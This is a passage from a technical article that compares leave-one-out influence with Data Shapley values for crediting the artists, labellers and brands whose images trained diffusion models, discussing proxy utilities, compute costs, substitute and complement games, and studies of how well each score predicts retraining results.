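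They trained from scratch only on CIFAR-20. For the artists they fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion, and for the brands they used LoRA to fine-tune the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev. In the last two experiments, the "real" utility of a coalition therefore also comes from a fine-tuned model.

The table gives the root-mean-square error in the utility as a fraction of its range:

| Substitute for training on the coalition | Labellers | Artists | Brands |
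|---|---|---|---|
| Training again with another seed | 0.053 | 0.082 | 0.116 |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 0.150 | 0.166 | 0.296 |
| Prompting the full model | 0.071 | 0.124 | 0.265 |

The first row shows how much error training noise alone would cause. On CIFAR-20, the proxy's error is close to that level. For the brands, its error is more than twice as large and only slightly smaller than that of sparsified fine-tuning.

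The correlations differ more sharply between the experiments. On CIFAR-20, the proxy accounted for 94% of the variance in the real FID and 92% of the variance in the Inception Score. For the artists, it accounted for only 33% of the variance in the aesthetic score. For the brands, it accounted for 31% of the variance in diversity and 15% in LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people.

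CIFAR-20 is probably an easy case for the proxy. FID and Inception Score depend heavily on which classes appear among the generated images, and the proxy reproduces the mix of classes exactly. For example, a coalition of two labellers yields images of two classes whether a new model or the full model generates them. An aesthetic score depends more on the quality of the images, which the proxy cannot adjust to the coalition.

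As the bound suggests, the error was largest where the paired images differed most. For the brands' LPIPS utility, the correlation between the error and the distance between the paired images was 0.90. However, this does not help a user who has no retrained models to compare.

### What the full model learned from the others

The full model has already learned from contributors outside the coalition. When the program prompts it for a painting by A, its training on paintings by B and C may still improve the picture, even though the prompt doesn't mention B or C.

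The effect is easiest to see when the utility is the average aesthetic score. Let m_i be the number of paintings by artist i, and a_i the average score of the pictures that the full model generates under that artist's name. The proxy utility is then a weighted average:

v̂(S) = Σ m_i · a_i / Σ m_i, with both sums over the artists i in S

This formula does not account for how training on one artist's paintings affects the pictures generated in another's style. Suppose C's paintings greatly improve the pictures generated under A's and B's names, while pictures under C's own name remain mediocre. Training without C would lower the real utility, but dropping C from the prompts raises the proxy, so C's LOO score under the proxy is negative.

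If every artist has supplied the same number of paintings, the proxy LOO score and the proxy Shapley value rank the artists in the same order, by a_i alone. Any difference between the two rankings must therefore come from sampling error, the trees or differences in the number of paintings per artist. The proxy with this utility cannot show how interactions during training would make LOO influence differ from the Shapley value.

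The stability assumption is most doubtful for small coalitions. A model for a single class of CIFAR-20 is trained on 500 images instead of 10,000 and may well memorise some of them. KernelSHAP's sampling scheme, which SurrogateSHAP also uses, draws the smallest and largest coalitions most often. The assumption should hold better for LOO influence, which removes only one player at a time.

SurrogateSHAP also needs labels that identify the contributors. Lu and colleagues assume that each label belongs to one contributor and advise against relying on the method where prompts overlap. In the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, every training image had the same caption, "a Post-Impressionist painting". SurrogateSHAP could not have scored the artists in that model, because all coalitions would have had the same prompt and therefore the same proxy utility. Web photographs present the same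 problem when their captions describe the subject without naming the photographer.

### Hours for both scores

Lu and colleagues took an average of 234.36 minutes to evaluate one coalition on CIFAR-20 with retraining, 27.42 with sparsified fine-tuning and 10.72 with prompting the full model, including image generation. In the same order, the times were 128.83, 14.15 and 10.92 minutes for the artists, and 105.24, 54.33 and 35.23 for the brands. They used 600, 700 and 800 coalitions, respectively, to estimate the Shapley values.

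Multiplying the minutes by the number of coalitions (n + 1 for the LOO scores of n players) gives the total hours:

| Score and method | 20 labellers | 258 artists | 100 brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO, training | 82 | 556 | 177 |
| LOO, sparsified fine-tuning | 10 | 61 | 91 |
| LOO, prompting | 4 | 47 | 59 |
| Shapley, training | 2,344 | 1,503 | 1,403 |
| Shapley, sparsified fine-tuning | 274 | 165 | 724 |
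| Shapley, prompting | 107 | 127 | 470 |

The faster methods also need a trained full model, but the table leaves out its training time because the model normally exists already. The minutes can't be compared with those of Lin and colleagues, who used different models and hardware. Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-20 model, for example, processed about six times as many images during training.

For the artists, computing Shapley values by prompting takes less than a quarter of the time of exact LOO because it avoids training. When both scores use the same method, LOO is faster in all three experiments, by a factor of 29 for the labellers, 8 for the brands and 2.7 for the artists. The factor depends on how many coalitions the Shapley estimate uses for each player, and Lu and colleagues used fewer than three per artist.

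Exact LOO is faster than Shapley by prompting for the labellers (82 hours against 107) and for the brands (177 hours against 470). On CIFAR-20, evaluating 600 coalitions by prompting takes as long as about 27 training runs, so exact LOO is faster for up to about 26 players. For the brands, evaluating 800 coalitions takes as long as 268 training runs. Prompting makes each of these evaluations only three times faster because it removes the training time but still requires generating images with FLUX.1-dev, which is slow.

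The hours given for computing LOO by retraining allow only one run per player, with no averaging over training noise. The 600 retrainings used for the labellers' Shapley values would be enough to train 30 models for each labeller, all without that labeller's data. A fair comparison of the two scores would give both the same computing time and use LOO's share for repeated runs.

Approximations that save compute may be less reliable for LOO, however, because the differences it measures are so small. When Lin and colleagues estimated the labellers' LOO scores by fine-tuning, the LDS was −66% without pruning and 27% with it, compared with 31% for retraining. *GUDA* also approximates LOO scores for groups, replacing each retraining with a short unlearning run that starts from the trained model.

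Prompting could take even less time than the table suggests. The pictures that the full model generates for a given artist do not depend on the coalition, so the program could generate them once and reuse them. Lu and colleagues measured the aesthetic score on 150 pictures per coalition, which makes 105,000 pictures for 700 coalitions. Generating 150 pictures for each of the 258 artists would take only 38,700, and the program could calculate any coalition's average score from those. Adding coalitions would then take almost no extra computation and would reduce the sampling error, but the gap between the proxy and real training would remain.

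### Scores for single images and single outputs

Scoring each of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-20 by leave-one-out retraining would take about 39,000 hours (four and a half years) on the same hardware. Shapley values would take at least as long with KernelSHAP, which needs at least 9,999 coalitions to determine 10,000 scores, and more for reliable estimates. Even with sparsified fine-tuning, 10,000 coalitions would take about 4,600 hours.

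Prompting does not help here because the 500 images in each class share a label. Gradient methods such as DAS can estimate LOO influence at this scale in hours rather than years. Lu and colleagues note that the comparable shortcut for Shapley values, In-Run Data Shapley, was designed for single data points and does not extend naturally to groups.

Attributing many generated pictures separately takes additional computation. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast-DataShapley* that each new output has its own utility and therefore its own set of Shapley values. The coalition models are the same for every output, so anyone who keeps them only has to evaluate each new picture on all of them, without the retraining that the paper describes as necessary. For CIFAR-20, storing 600 models with 10.4 million parameters each would take about 25 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter.

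Sun and colleagues remove even this step by training an explainer, a network that takes an input and a predicted class and outputs a Shapley value for every training example. They train it on coalition utilities by minimising the KernelSHAP error, so they need no exact Shapley values. Once trained, the explainer scores the training data for a new prediction immediately.

Sun and colleagues also reduce the computation needed to train the explainer. One variant measures each coalition model's utility after a few passes through the data. Another groups similar training examples. When scoring an example, it treats the examples in the same group as individual players and each other group as a single player. With 10,000 examples in 100 equal groups, this leaves 199 players (100 examples and 99 groups) instead of 10,000. They tested these methods on image classifiers, where the utility is the probability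 assigned to a class. A version for image generators would need a utility that is equally quick to measure.

*DoTA* avoids training coalition models by changing the utility. It first narrows the training set to a smaller group of candidate images, which become the players. It then defines v(S) as minus the energy distance between the features of the images in S and those of the generated images:

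energy distance = 2 × average ‖a − b‖ − average ‖a − a′‖ − average ‖b − b′‖

Here a and a′ are feature vectors of training images in S, and b and b′ are feature vectors of generated images. The distance is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. It can compare the images' meaning, structure or style, depending on the features chosen.

Evaluating a coalition then takes only arithmetic on stored vectors, so KernelSHAP can use as many coalitions as it needs. But the resulting scores are Shapley values of resemblance and do not depend on which images the generator trained on.

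## When the two rankings agree and when they differ

LOO influence and the Data Shapley value are different averages of the same marginal contributions. They can differ only if what a player adds depends on who else is in the coalition. If it doesn't, the utility is additive:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ a_i over the players i in S

Player i then adds a_i to the value of every coalition, including the coalition of all the others, so the LOO influence and the Shapley value both equal a_i. Any other weighted average over coalition sizes also equals a_i.

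LOO scores equal Shapley values when utility is additive, meaning that each player adds the same amount to every coalition. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, state that LOO scores can never be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. They write the Shapley value as 1/n of the LOO score plus the contributions from orders in which the player does not come last, and conclude that the scores must differ because the second part is not zero. With additive utility, however, the second part is (n − 1)/n of the LOO score, so the sum equals the LOO score. The network flows that the paper proves to be Shapley values are additive in this way.

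### Comparing two players at a time

The rankings can also agree when the utility is not additive. Take two players, i and j, and let R be the coalition of everyone else. The term v(N) appears in both LOO scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

LOO(i) − LOO(j) = v(R with i) − v(R with j)

Shapley(i) − Shapley(j) = average of [v(S with i) − v(S with j)]

The average runs over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j, with equal total weight for each coalition size. Shapley therefore compares the two players as additions to coalitions of every size, while LOO compares them only as additions to the coalition of all other players. If i is the better addition to every coalition S, both scores rank i higher.

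If utility is the square root of the number of training images, and artist A supplies 16 images and artist B supplies 9, the LOO scores are 5 − 3 = 2 for A and 5 − 4 = 1 for B. The Shapley values are 3 and 2. Both methods rank A first, as they would for any utility that depends only on the number of images and rises with it. They can rank two players in opposite orders only if which one adds more utility depends on who else is present.

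### Substitutes and complements

Suppose artists A and B both paint lighthouses in much the same style, and C paints something else. The utility is 6 if the training data includes at least one of A and B, plus 2 if it includes C. Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other remains, so both have a LOO score of 0. C has a LOO score of 2. If the artists are added in a random order, A comes before B half the time and adds 6, and otherwise adds nothing, so A's Shapley value is 3. B's value is also 3, and C's is 2.

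Now suppose A supplies watercolours, B supplies portraits, and the developer wants watercolour portraits. A and B together add 6 to the utility, but either one without the other adds nothing. C still adds 4. Removing either A or B lowers the utility by 6, so each has a leave-one-out value of 6. In a random order, A adds 6 only if it comes after B, which happens half the time, so A's Shapley value is again 3.

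| Game and score | A | B | C | Sum of scores | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, LOO | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Substitutes, Shapley | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Complements, LOO | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Complements, Shapley | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

LOO and Shapley give opposite rankings in both games. LOO ranks C first in the game with substitutes and last in the game with complements, while Shapley ranks it last in the first game and first in the second. The LOO scores leave 6 of the 8 units unassigned in the game with substitutes and assign the same 6 units twice in the game with complements.

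If every player adds less as the coalition grows, each player's LOO score is at most its Shapley value. The inequality reverses if every player adds more as the coalition grows. Large image collections probably contain more substitutes than complements, since most images have many close alternatives.

### Near-duplicate images

The game with substitutes is an idealised version of what happens with near-duplicate images. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the same effect for parts of a language model. If two parts do the same essential job and only one is needed, both have LOO scores of zero but equal, positive Shapley values. With real images the LOO scores may not be exactly zero, because a second copy doubles the picture's weight in the training loss.

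Deleting every image with a LOO score of zero would remove both A and B and lose 6 units of utility. The Shapley value does not predict the result of a deletion either. A's Shapley value is 3, but removing A alone loses nothing and removing both artists loses 6.

The reversal also depends on the number of copies. With k interchangeable artists, each has a Shapley value of 6/k. Four of them would have 1.5 each, less than C's 2, so C would rank first under both scores. An image with dozens of near-duplicates can therefore rank low by both Shapley and LOO, even if the group as a whole matters a great deal.

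Shapley values also give contributors a reason to submit copies. If A uploads the same pictures under a second name, the three interchangeable players each have a value of 2. A's total rises from 3 to 4, and B's share falls from 3 to 2. All three players have a LOO score of zero, so A would gain nothing by copying.

### Interactions between pairs and groups

Both games consist of separate contributions plus an interaction between A and B:

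v(S) = Σ a_i over the players in S + Σ b_ij over the pairs in S

For the lighthouse painters, a is 6 for both A and B, and their interaction b is −6. For the watercolours and portraits, a is 0 and b is 6. LOO counts each of a player's pairwise interactions in full, because everyone else is already present. Shapley counts half of each, because the other player joins first in half of the orders. For an interaction among three players, LOO gives each player the full amount and Shapley gives each a third.

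If A and B are merged into a single player, both games become additive, so Data Shapley and leave-one-out give the same scores. The merged player scores 6 in both games, and the other player scores 2 with substitutes and 4 with complements. Redefining the players can therefore remove a disagreement between the rankings. Treating an artist's whole portfolio as one player removes the effect of overlap within the portfolio, but not the effect of overlap with other artists' work.

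When all interactions are between pairs, a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values, as it does for A and B. This isn't true of LOO. The two lighthouse painters have a joint LOO score of 6, although their separate scores add up to zero.

### Shapley values from a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, changed the utility so that a single training run is enough to compute the scores. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, gives each training step its own utility. Let the query be the example whose loss the user wants to explain. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, the utility at step t is

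v_t(S) = query's loss before step t − query's loss after a step using only the images in S

Only images in the batch at step t can affect v_t, the utility at that step. The total utility is the sum of v_t over all steps, so by linearity each image's score is the sum of its scores at each step.

The method then approximates each step by a Taylor expansion. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η_t, the first-order approximation is

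v_t(S) ≈ η_t × Σ g_q · g_i over the images i in S

where g_q is the gradient of the query's loss and g_i is the gradient of image i's loss. This utility is additive, so the Shapley value, the LOO score and every other weighting all equal η_t × g_q · g_i. Adding this up over every step that uses the image gives the TracIn-Ideal score, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020 without any reference to Shapley values. To first order, then, the choice between LOO and Shapley disappears.

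The second-order approximation restores the interactions between images in the same batch:

Shapley(i) at step t ≈ η_t × g_q · g_i − (η_t² / 2) × g_iᵀ H_q (Σ g_j over the whole batch)

H_q is the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss. If the batch contains several images similar to i, the second term is large and lowers each image's value.

A model with one parameter w shows the size of the effect. Suppose that w starts at 0 and that the query and two identical training images each have the loss ½(w − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.4, a step using one copy moves w to 0.4 and lowers the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.18. A step using both copies instead moves w to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 0.02.

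| Score | Each copy | Sum | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order (both scores) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Second-order LOO | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Second-order Shapley | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The first-order scores add up to more than the entire initial loss. The second-order results are exact here because the loss is quadratic.

If the copies are in different batches, the first lowers the loss by 0.32, while the second is applied to the improved model and lowers it by only about 0.12. The formula can therefore give identical images different scores depending on when the program processes them, much as a single random order of permutation sampling would.

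This utility also differs from the utility of a model trained on S. Each step starts from parameters that everyone's data has already shaped, and the calculation varies only which images are used next. An artist whose early contribution made later learning possible therefore gets no credit for the later improvement.

### What In-Run Data Shapley has been used for

Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training much slower. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this by calculating the dot products of gradients without forming each gradient. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input and its output gradient, so the dot product of two examples' gradients equals the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their output gradients. Ordinary training already computes these inputs and output gradients, so first-order scores add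 almost no time. Second-order scores roughly double training time.

The demonstration used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and text from the Pile, a large text collection. For a single step, the first-order approximation had a relative error below 10%, and the second-order one below 4%. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. A new model trained without the texts with negative values reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

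Another test used new texts written on the same topic as a training text and measured where the original ranked among about 320,000 candidates. Its average rank was 145.6 by first-order scores, 141.6 by second-order scores and 292 by an influence function, which approximates LOO. The small gap between the first two suggests that interactions within a batch matter little at ordinary learning rates. Retraining could still give different LOO and Shapley rankings, because the in-run utility leaves out interactions that build up over many steps.

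In-Run Data Shapley appears to have no published use on an image generator. One obstacle is that the query must exist before training begins, so it can't be a picture generated by the trained model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving intermediate versions of the model and approximating the scores from those. Real photographs set aside before training would also work as queries, but the model's loss on them is a poor substitute for a global property such as diversity.

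Both formulas are linear in g_i, so a contributor's in-run value is the sum of the values of its images. The objection by Lu and colleagues that the method does not suit groups therefore seems too strong. The more serious problem for crediting artists is that the in-run utility never represents a model trained without the artist's work.

### The first-order score on diffusion models

The closest equivalent for image generators is Diffusion-TracIn, which *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds from the same gradient products. At each of several saved checkpoints, the method averages the generated picture's gradient over noise levels and random noise. It multiplies this average by the training image's gradient, taken at the noise level used for that image in training, and by the learning rate, then adds up the results across checkpoints.

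Xie and colleagues found that the length of a training image's gradient depends heavily on the noise level, and tends to be greatest when the image is nearly all noise. To demonstrate the effect, they used a generator trained on 10,000 paintings. They took 500 of these with almost no influence on a given picture and recalculated their influence scores at the noise level where each painting's gradient was longest. The 500 paintings rose by an average of 4,287 places when ranked by the size of their influence. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) describes the same bias in video models.

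The longer gradient accurately reflects a single training step, because it did move the parameters further. Using a few checkpoints to represent the whole run causes a problem, because one random noise level then stands for the many levels at which the model trained on the image between checkpoints.

Xie and colleagues correct the bias by rescaling the gradients. The rescaled scores are more specific to the generated picture, but they no longer add up to the fall in its loss, so they lose their link to the Shapley value. Scores that keep this link can still predict poorly. For example, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* reports a very low LDS for TracIn.

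### Training with Adam

The in-run formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to scale each parameter's update separately. An image's effect on the model therefore depends on the gradients of the images before it.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated Shapley values by retraining the same model on the same data with each of two optimisers. Because the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058, they conclude that the value of data depends on the optimiser. That may be right, but Wang and Jia found that repeated Shapley estimates with the same optimiser can also disagree almost completely, so part of the difference could be noise.

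To adapt the method to Adam, Ding and colleagues hold its running averages fixed within each step and approximate the update as a linear function of the current gradients. This makes the step's utility additive again, so LOO and Shapley still coincide at first order. In sentiment classification of film reviews, the new scores correlated above 0.99 with the measured changes in utility. The paper gives two correlations for the plain formula, 0.11 and 0.74, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Training ran at about 95% of its normal speed.

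These results are a reason to distrust gradient products that assume plain gradient descent when a diffusion model was trained with Adam, but Ding and colleagues ran their experiments on language tasks.

### Nearest-neighbour models

In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared LOO and Shapley for a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a query by a vote among the K training points closest to it. The utility is the share of the K votes that go to the correct label.

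Number the training points from nearest to farthest, and let c_i be 1 if point i has the correct label and 0 otherwise. The LOO score is

LOO(i) = (c_i − c_{K+1}) / K for the K nearest points, and 0 for all others

Removing one of the K nearest points lets in the next one, and removing any other point changes nothing. The Shapley values follow from a formula by Jia and colleagues, which starts at the farthest point, N, and works inwards:

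Shapley(N) = c_N / N

Shapley(i) = Shapley(i + 1) + [(c_i − c_{i+1}) / K] × [min(K, i) / i]

With K = 1 and four training points, the scores might be:

| Point, from nearest | Label | LOO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | wrong | 0 | −0.17 |
| 3 | correct | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | 0 |

LOO gives points 2, 3 and 4 the same value. Shapley gives point 2 a negative value because point 2 would cause the classifier to make errors if point 1 were missing and point 3 were present.

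Wu, Sun and colleagues say a score preserves order for two points if the higher-scoring one is also expected to add more to a random dataset. They prove that Shapley does this for every pair with different scores, as long as the random dataset can include points farther away than the two being scored. LOO does it only when both points are among the K nearest. For a single query, LOO fails by tying points, not by reversing their order, because a point outside the K nearest always scores zero.

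The criterion inherently favours Shapley because it concerns adding points to a random dataset. But by definition, LOO gives the exact effect of removing one point from the full dataset.

In a more practical test from the same paper, Wu, Sun and colleagues scored 1,000 handwritten digits from one collection by how well they helped to classify digits from another, then retrained on only those with positive scores. Accuracy on the second collection was 31.7% before selection. With scores from the nearest-neighbour model, it rose to 47.0% for Shapley and 37.4% for LOO. With scores from retraining, it was 44.9% for Shapley and 29.4% for LOO.

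The nearest-neighbour comparison is more informative because that model has no random training noise and both scores use the same utility. But the two scores may keep different numbers of digits, which could explain some of the gap.

### Differentially private training

The second theorem in *Scalability vs. Utility* concerns differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example can change the resulting model much. Let ε′(n) be a bound on how much one example can change the utility when there are n examples. With N training examples,

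largest LOO score ≤ ε′(N − 1)

largest Shapley value ≤ average of ε′(1), ε′(2), …, ε′(N − 1)

For typical private training methods, ε′ falls as the dataset grows. The LOO bound uses only the smallest value of ε′, while the Shapley bound also includes the larger values for small datasets. If ε′(n) were 1/n, for example, the bounds for 10,001 examples would be 0.0001 for LOO and about 0.001 for Shapley.

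Wu, Sun and colleagues infer that Shapley has a better chance than leave-one-out of separating good data from bad, because its scores have a larger upper limit. But the actual scores could be far below their limits, so a larger limit does not mean that Shapley values differ more between examples or stand out more clearly from the noise in their estimates.

### How far the theorems apply to diffusion models

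Diffusion models resemble nearest-neighbour models in that the ideal noise prediction, on which the patch comparison is based, gives more weight to training images closer to the noisy input.

The proof of the order-preservation theorem still doesn't carry over to diffusion models. It assumes a fixed K and votes on a label, whereas their weights vary smoothly and spread over more images as the noise increases. A trained network's predictions also differ from the ideal ones.

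Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, study models in which only a small set of training points affects each prediction. They calculate Shapley values within that set and prove that the error is at most half the total strength of the interactions with points outside it. The bound is half the total because an outside point joins first in half of all orders. They warn that the error may be larger for highly nonconvex models, or models whose parameters all depend on one another. This warning applies to diffusion networks, which are nonconvex and share their parameters across all images.

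The mechanism behind the theorem probably carries over. If the next-closest image can replace a removed one, the removed image will have a leave-one-out score near zero, however useful it would be in a smaller collection.

The privacy theorem has a weaker connection to diffusion models. Wu, Sun and colleagues extend it to any stable training method, meaning one whose result barely changes when an example is removed. Diffusion models trained on large, separate sets of faces generate nearly identical pictures, which suggests this stability. But similar pictures don't establish the worst-case bound that the theorem needs, and small changes early in training can lead to different networks.

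### What a linear fit over random subsets measures

A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a model's behaviour from which examples are in its training set. To fit one, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and estimate a coefficient for each example. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what these coefficients measure.

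Suppose that each player joins the training set independently with probability p. The best linear fit, in the sense of least squares, then gives player i the coefficient

θ_i = average of [v(S with i) − v(S without i)]

where S is a random coalition of the others, each included with probability p. This is an average marginal contribution for coalitions that hold about a fraction p of the players. At p = 0.5 it is the Banzhaf value. As p approaches 1, it approaches LOO influence. The Shapley value is the average of θ_i over all values of p from 0 to 1.

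For the lighthouse painters, A adds 6 whenever B is absent, so A's coefficient is 6(1 − p). For the watercolours and portraits, A's coefficient is 6p.

| p | Substitutes: A | Substitutes: C | Complements: A | Complements: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1 (LOO) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average over p (Shapley) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

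The order changes at p = 2/3 in both games. This affects the LDS because, in a large collection, a random subset containing a fixed fraction α of the players is much like one drawn with p = α. In games like these, the Shapley order would score higher on the LDS at α = 0.5 and the LOO order would score higher at α = 0.75, although neither the Shapley value nor the LOO score is exactly what the LDS tests.

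The error of the best linear fit comes entirely from interactions. At p = 0.5, the utility for the lighthouse painters has a variance of 7.75. The interaction accounts for 2.25 of that, so even a linear fit with perfect coefficients leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to estimate this error without fitting a datamodel. They train pairs of models on overlapping subsets and average the product of the two outputs. If ρ measures the overlap, from 0 for independent subsets to 1 for identical ones, the average is

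h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

B₀ comes from the constant part of the function, B₁ comes from the players' separate contributions, and the later terms come from interactions among two or more players. Measuring h at a few values of ρ gives estimates of B₀ and B₁, and subtracting both from h(1) leaves the part due to interactions. The number of models needed does not grow with the number of training examples, so the method could be practical for small image generators.

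For almost half of 1,000 test examples for a classifier, interactions accounted for less than a tenth of the total. However, the total includes the constant B₀, so an output that hardly depends on the training data also counts as nearly linear. The result describes only subsets of one typical size, so utility could be close to additive there but not in very small coalitions or near the full dataset.

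Suppose a classifier recognises an object only if its training set includes more than half of a group of related images. If most of the group is usually present, removing one image rarely matters, but removing many makes the classifier fail. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, with this kind of utility, the effect of removing a large part of the group can be exponentially greater than the sum of the effects of removing each image alone.

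They also consider a smoother version in which the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve as related images are added. If the utility is the log-odds of a correct answer instead of its probability, the curve becomes a straight line. The utility is then additive, so LOO and Shapley agree exactly, even though the models and their training data have not changed.

### Changing the utility

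Ordinary changes of performance measure can reorder the scores too. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine and colleagues scored 100 training examples from each of several classification datasets, first by their effect on accuracy and then by their effect on the F1 score. They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if every pair of examples keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. Five of the eight datasets were:

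| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

A correlation of −0.47 means that switching from accuracy to F1 on that dataset reversed the order of about 74% of the pairs in the Shapley ranking, if there are no ties.

In the paper's analysis, accuracy and F1 both depend on how often the classifier correctly predicts "positive" and how often it predicts "positive" at all. To a first approximation, F1 rises with the number of correct positive predictions and doesn't depend on the total number, while accuracy rises with the correct ones but falls as the total grows. An example that makes the classifier predict "positive" more often can therefore rise in one ranking and fall in the other.

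The ranking can also depend on how a developer weights two aims. Suppose artist A scores 0.8 for image quality and 0.1 for diversity, and artist B scores 0.4 and 0.6. LOO and Shapley are both linear, so each artist's score for a weighted sum of the two aims is the same weighted sum of that artist's separate scores. A ranks higher if quality has more than about 56% of the weight, and B ranks higher if it has less.

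A comparison of leave-one-out (LOO) and Shapley rankings has to use the same utility for both, which is easy to overlook with image generators. Most gradient estimates of LOO influence measure effects on the diffusion loss. Lu and colleagues warn that these scores may not reflect effects on aesthetics or diversity, which training does not directly optimise.

If D-TRAK and KernelSHAP rank a set of artists differently by aesthetic score, the cause could be the utility, the choice of player, the gradient approximation or the weighting of coalition sizes. To isolate the weighting, researchers need to compute both rankings with the same utility, players and training procedure, as some experiments on image generators do.

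## Tests of both scores on the same image generators

Two studies computed LOO influence and Shapley values for the same contributors to the same diffusion models, then compared how well each score predicts the results of retraining. Lin and colleagues did this in their study of sparsified fine-tuning, and Lu and colleagues did it later in their study of SurrogateSHAP. Both studies come from one group at the University of Washington, and the first paper's four authors all worked on the second. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison.

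The first three rows below describe the earlier study, and the last three describe the later one.

| Dataset | Players | Generator | Utility | Models for LOO | Coalitions for Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, 10,000 photographs | 20 labellers | Unconditional, trained from scratch | Inception Score | 21 | 500 |
| CelebA-HQ, 895 portraits | 50 celebrities | Latent diffusion, trained from scratch | Diversity | 51 | 500 |
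| ArtBench, 5,000 paintings | 258 artists | Stable Diffusion with LoRA | Aesthetic score, 90th percentile | 259 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 labellers | Class-conditional, trained from scratch | Inception Score, FID | 21 | 600 |
| ArtBench | 258 artists | Stable Diffusion, fully fine-tuned | Aesthetic score, mean | 259 | 700 |
| Fashion products, 4,468 photographs | 100 brands | FLUX.1-dev with LoRA | Diversity, LPIPS | 101 | 800 |

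### Predicting the results of retraining

In the earlier study, Shapley values predicted the utilities of models trained on random halves of the players much better than LOO scores did. The table gives the LDS in percent at α = 0.5:

| Dataset | LOO | Shapley, sparsified fine-tuning | Shapley, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 30.7 | 61.5 | 70.6 |
| CelebA-HQ | −1.2 | 26.3 | 28.6 |
| ArtBench | 3.7 | 61.4 | 52.3 |

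The 61.4% for ArtBench may belong to a different method. The main results table lists it under sparsified fine-tuning, but two appendix tables list it under fine-tuning without pruning and give 51.6% for the sparsified version. Both figures are far above the LDS for LOO.

Lu and colleagues compared LOO with Shapley values from sparsified fine-tuning and from SurrogateSHAP, which prompts the full model instead of training new ones. Both estimates used the same number of coalitions. The LDS at α = 0.5 was:

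| Dataset and utility | LOO | Shapley, sparsified fine-tuning | Shapley, SurrogateSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, Inception Score | 48.3 | 40.0 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-20, FID | 34.8 | −14.1 | 51.2 |
| ArtBench, aesthetic score | −0.2 | 18.9 | 39.0 |
| Fashion, diversity | −3.9 | 20.3 | 32.4 |
| Fashion, LPIPS | −1.5 | 18.6 | 42.6 |

(The text of the paper gives 44.1% for SurrogateSHAP on ArtBench, but the results table has 39.0%.)

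SurrogateSHAP had the highest LDS in every row. But on CIFAR-20, the Shapley values estimated with sparsified fine-tuning had a lower LDS than LOO on both utilities. For FID, the LDS of the two Shapley estimates differed by 65 percentage points, with LOO between them, even though both are meant to approximate the same values. A poor estimate of the Shapley value can therefore be less useful than a LOO score.

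The two studies' results also conflict on CIFAR-20. With the Inception Score as the utility, sparsified Shapley had an LDS of 61.5% against LOO's 30.7% in the first study, but 40.0% against 48.3% in the second. Both studies used the same photographs, players and utility, but different generators. The first study's generator had 35.7 million parameters and took no class labels, while the second's had 10.4 million and took them. Either the best way to rank labellers depends on the generator, or the LDS varies a lot from one set of training runs to another.

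The accuracy of Shapley estimates also depends on the number of coalitions. When Lin and colleagues estimated the labellers' Shapley values from only 100 sparsified models, the LDS was −5.4%, compared with 30.7% for LOO. With 100 fully retrained models it was 48.8%. For FID in the later study, with a compute budget equal to ten full training runs, Shapley values from ordinary training and from sparsified fine-tuning both had a negative LDS, while SurrogateSHAP had an LDS of 41.2%. The LOO scores took 21 runs. With only about 20 training runs, LOO might do better than Shapley values estimated by training, though prompting the full model did better than either.

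### Whether the LDS favours Shapley

Because LOO measures the effect of removing a single player, the choice of α can determine which score has the higher LDS. With 20 labellers and α = 0.95, every test subset would lack exactly one labeller, so exact LOO scores would have an LDS of 100% by definition, apart from training noise. Neither study tested subsets that large, but both included α = 0.25 and α = 0.75.

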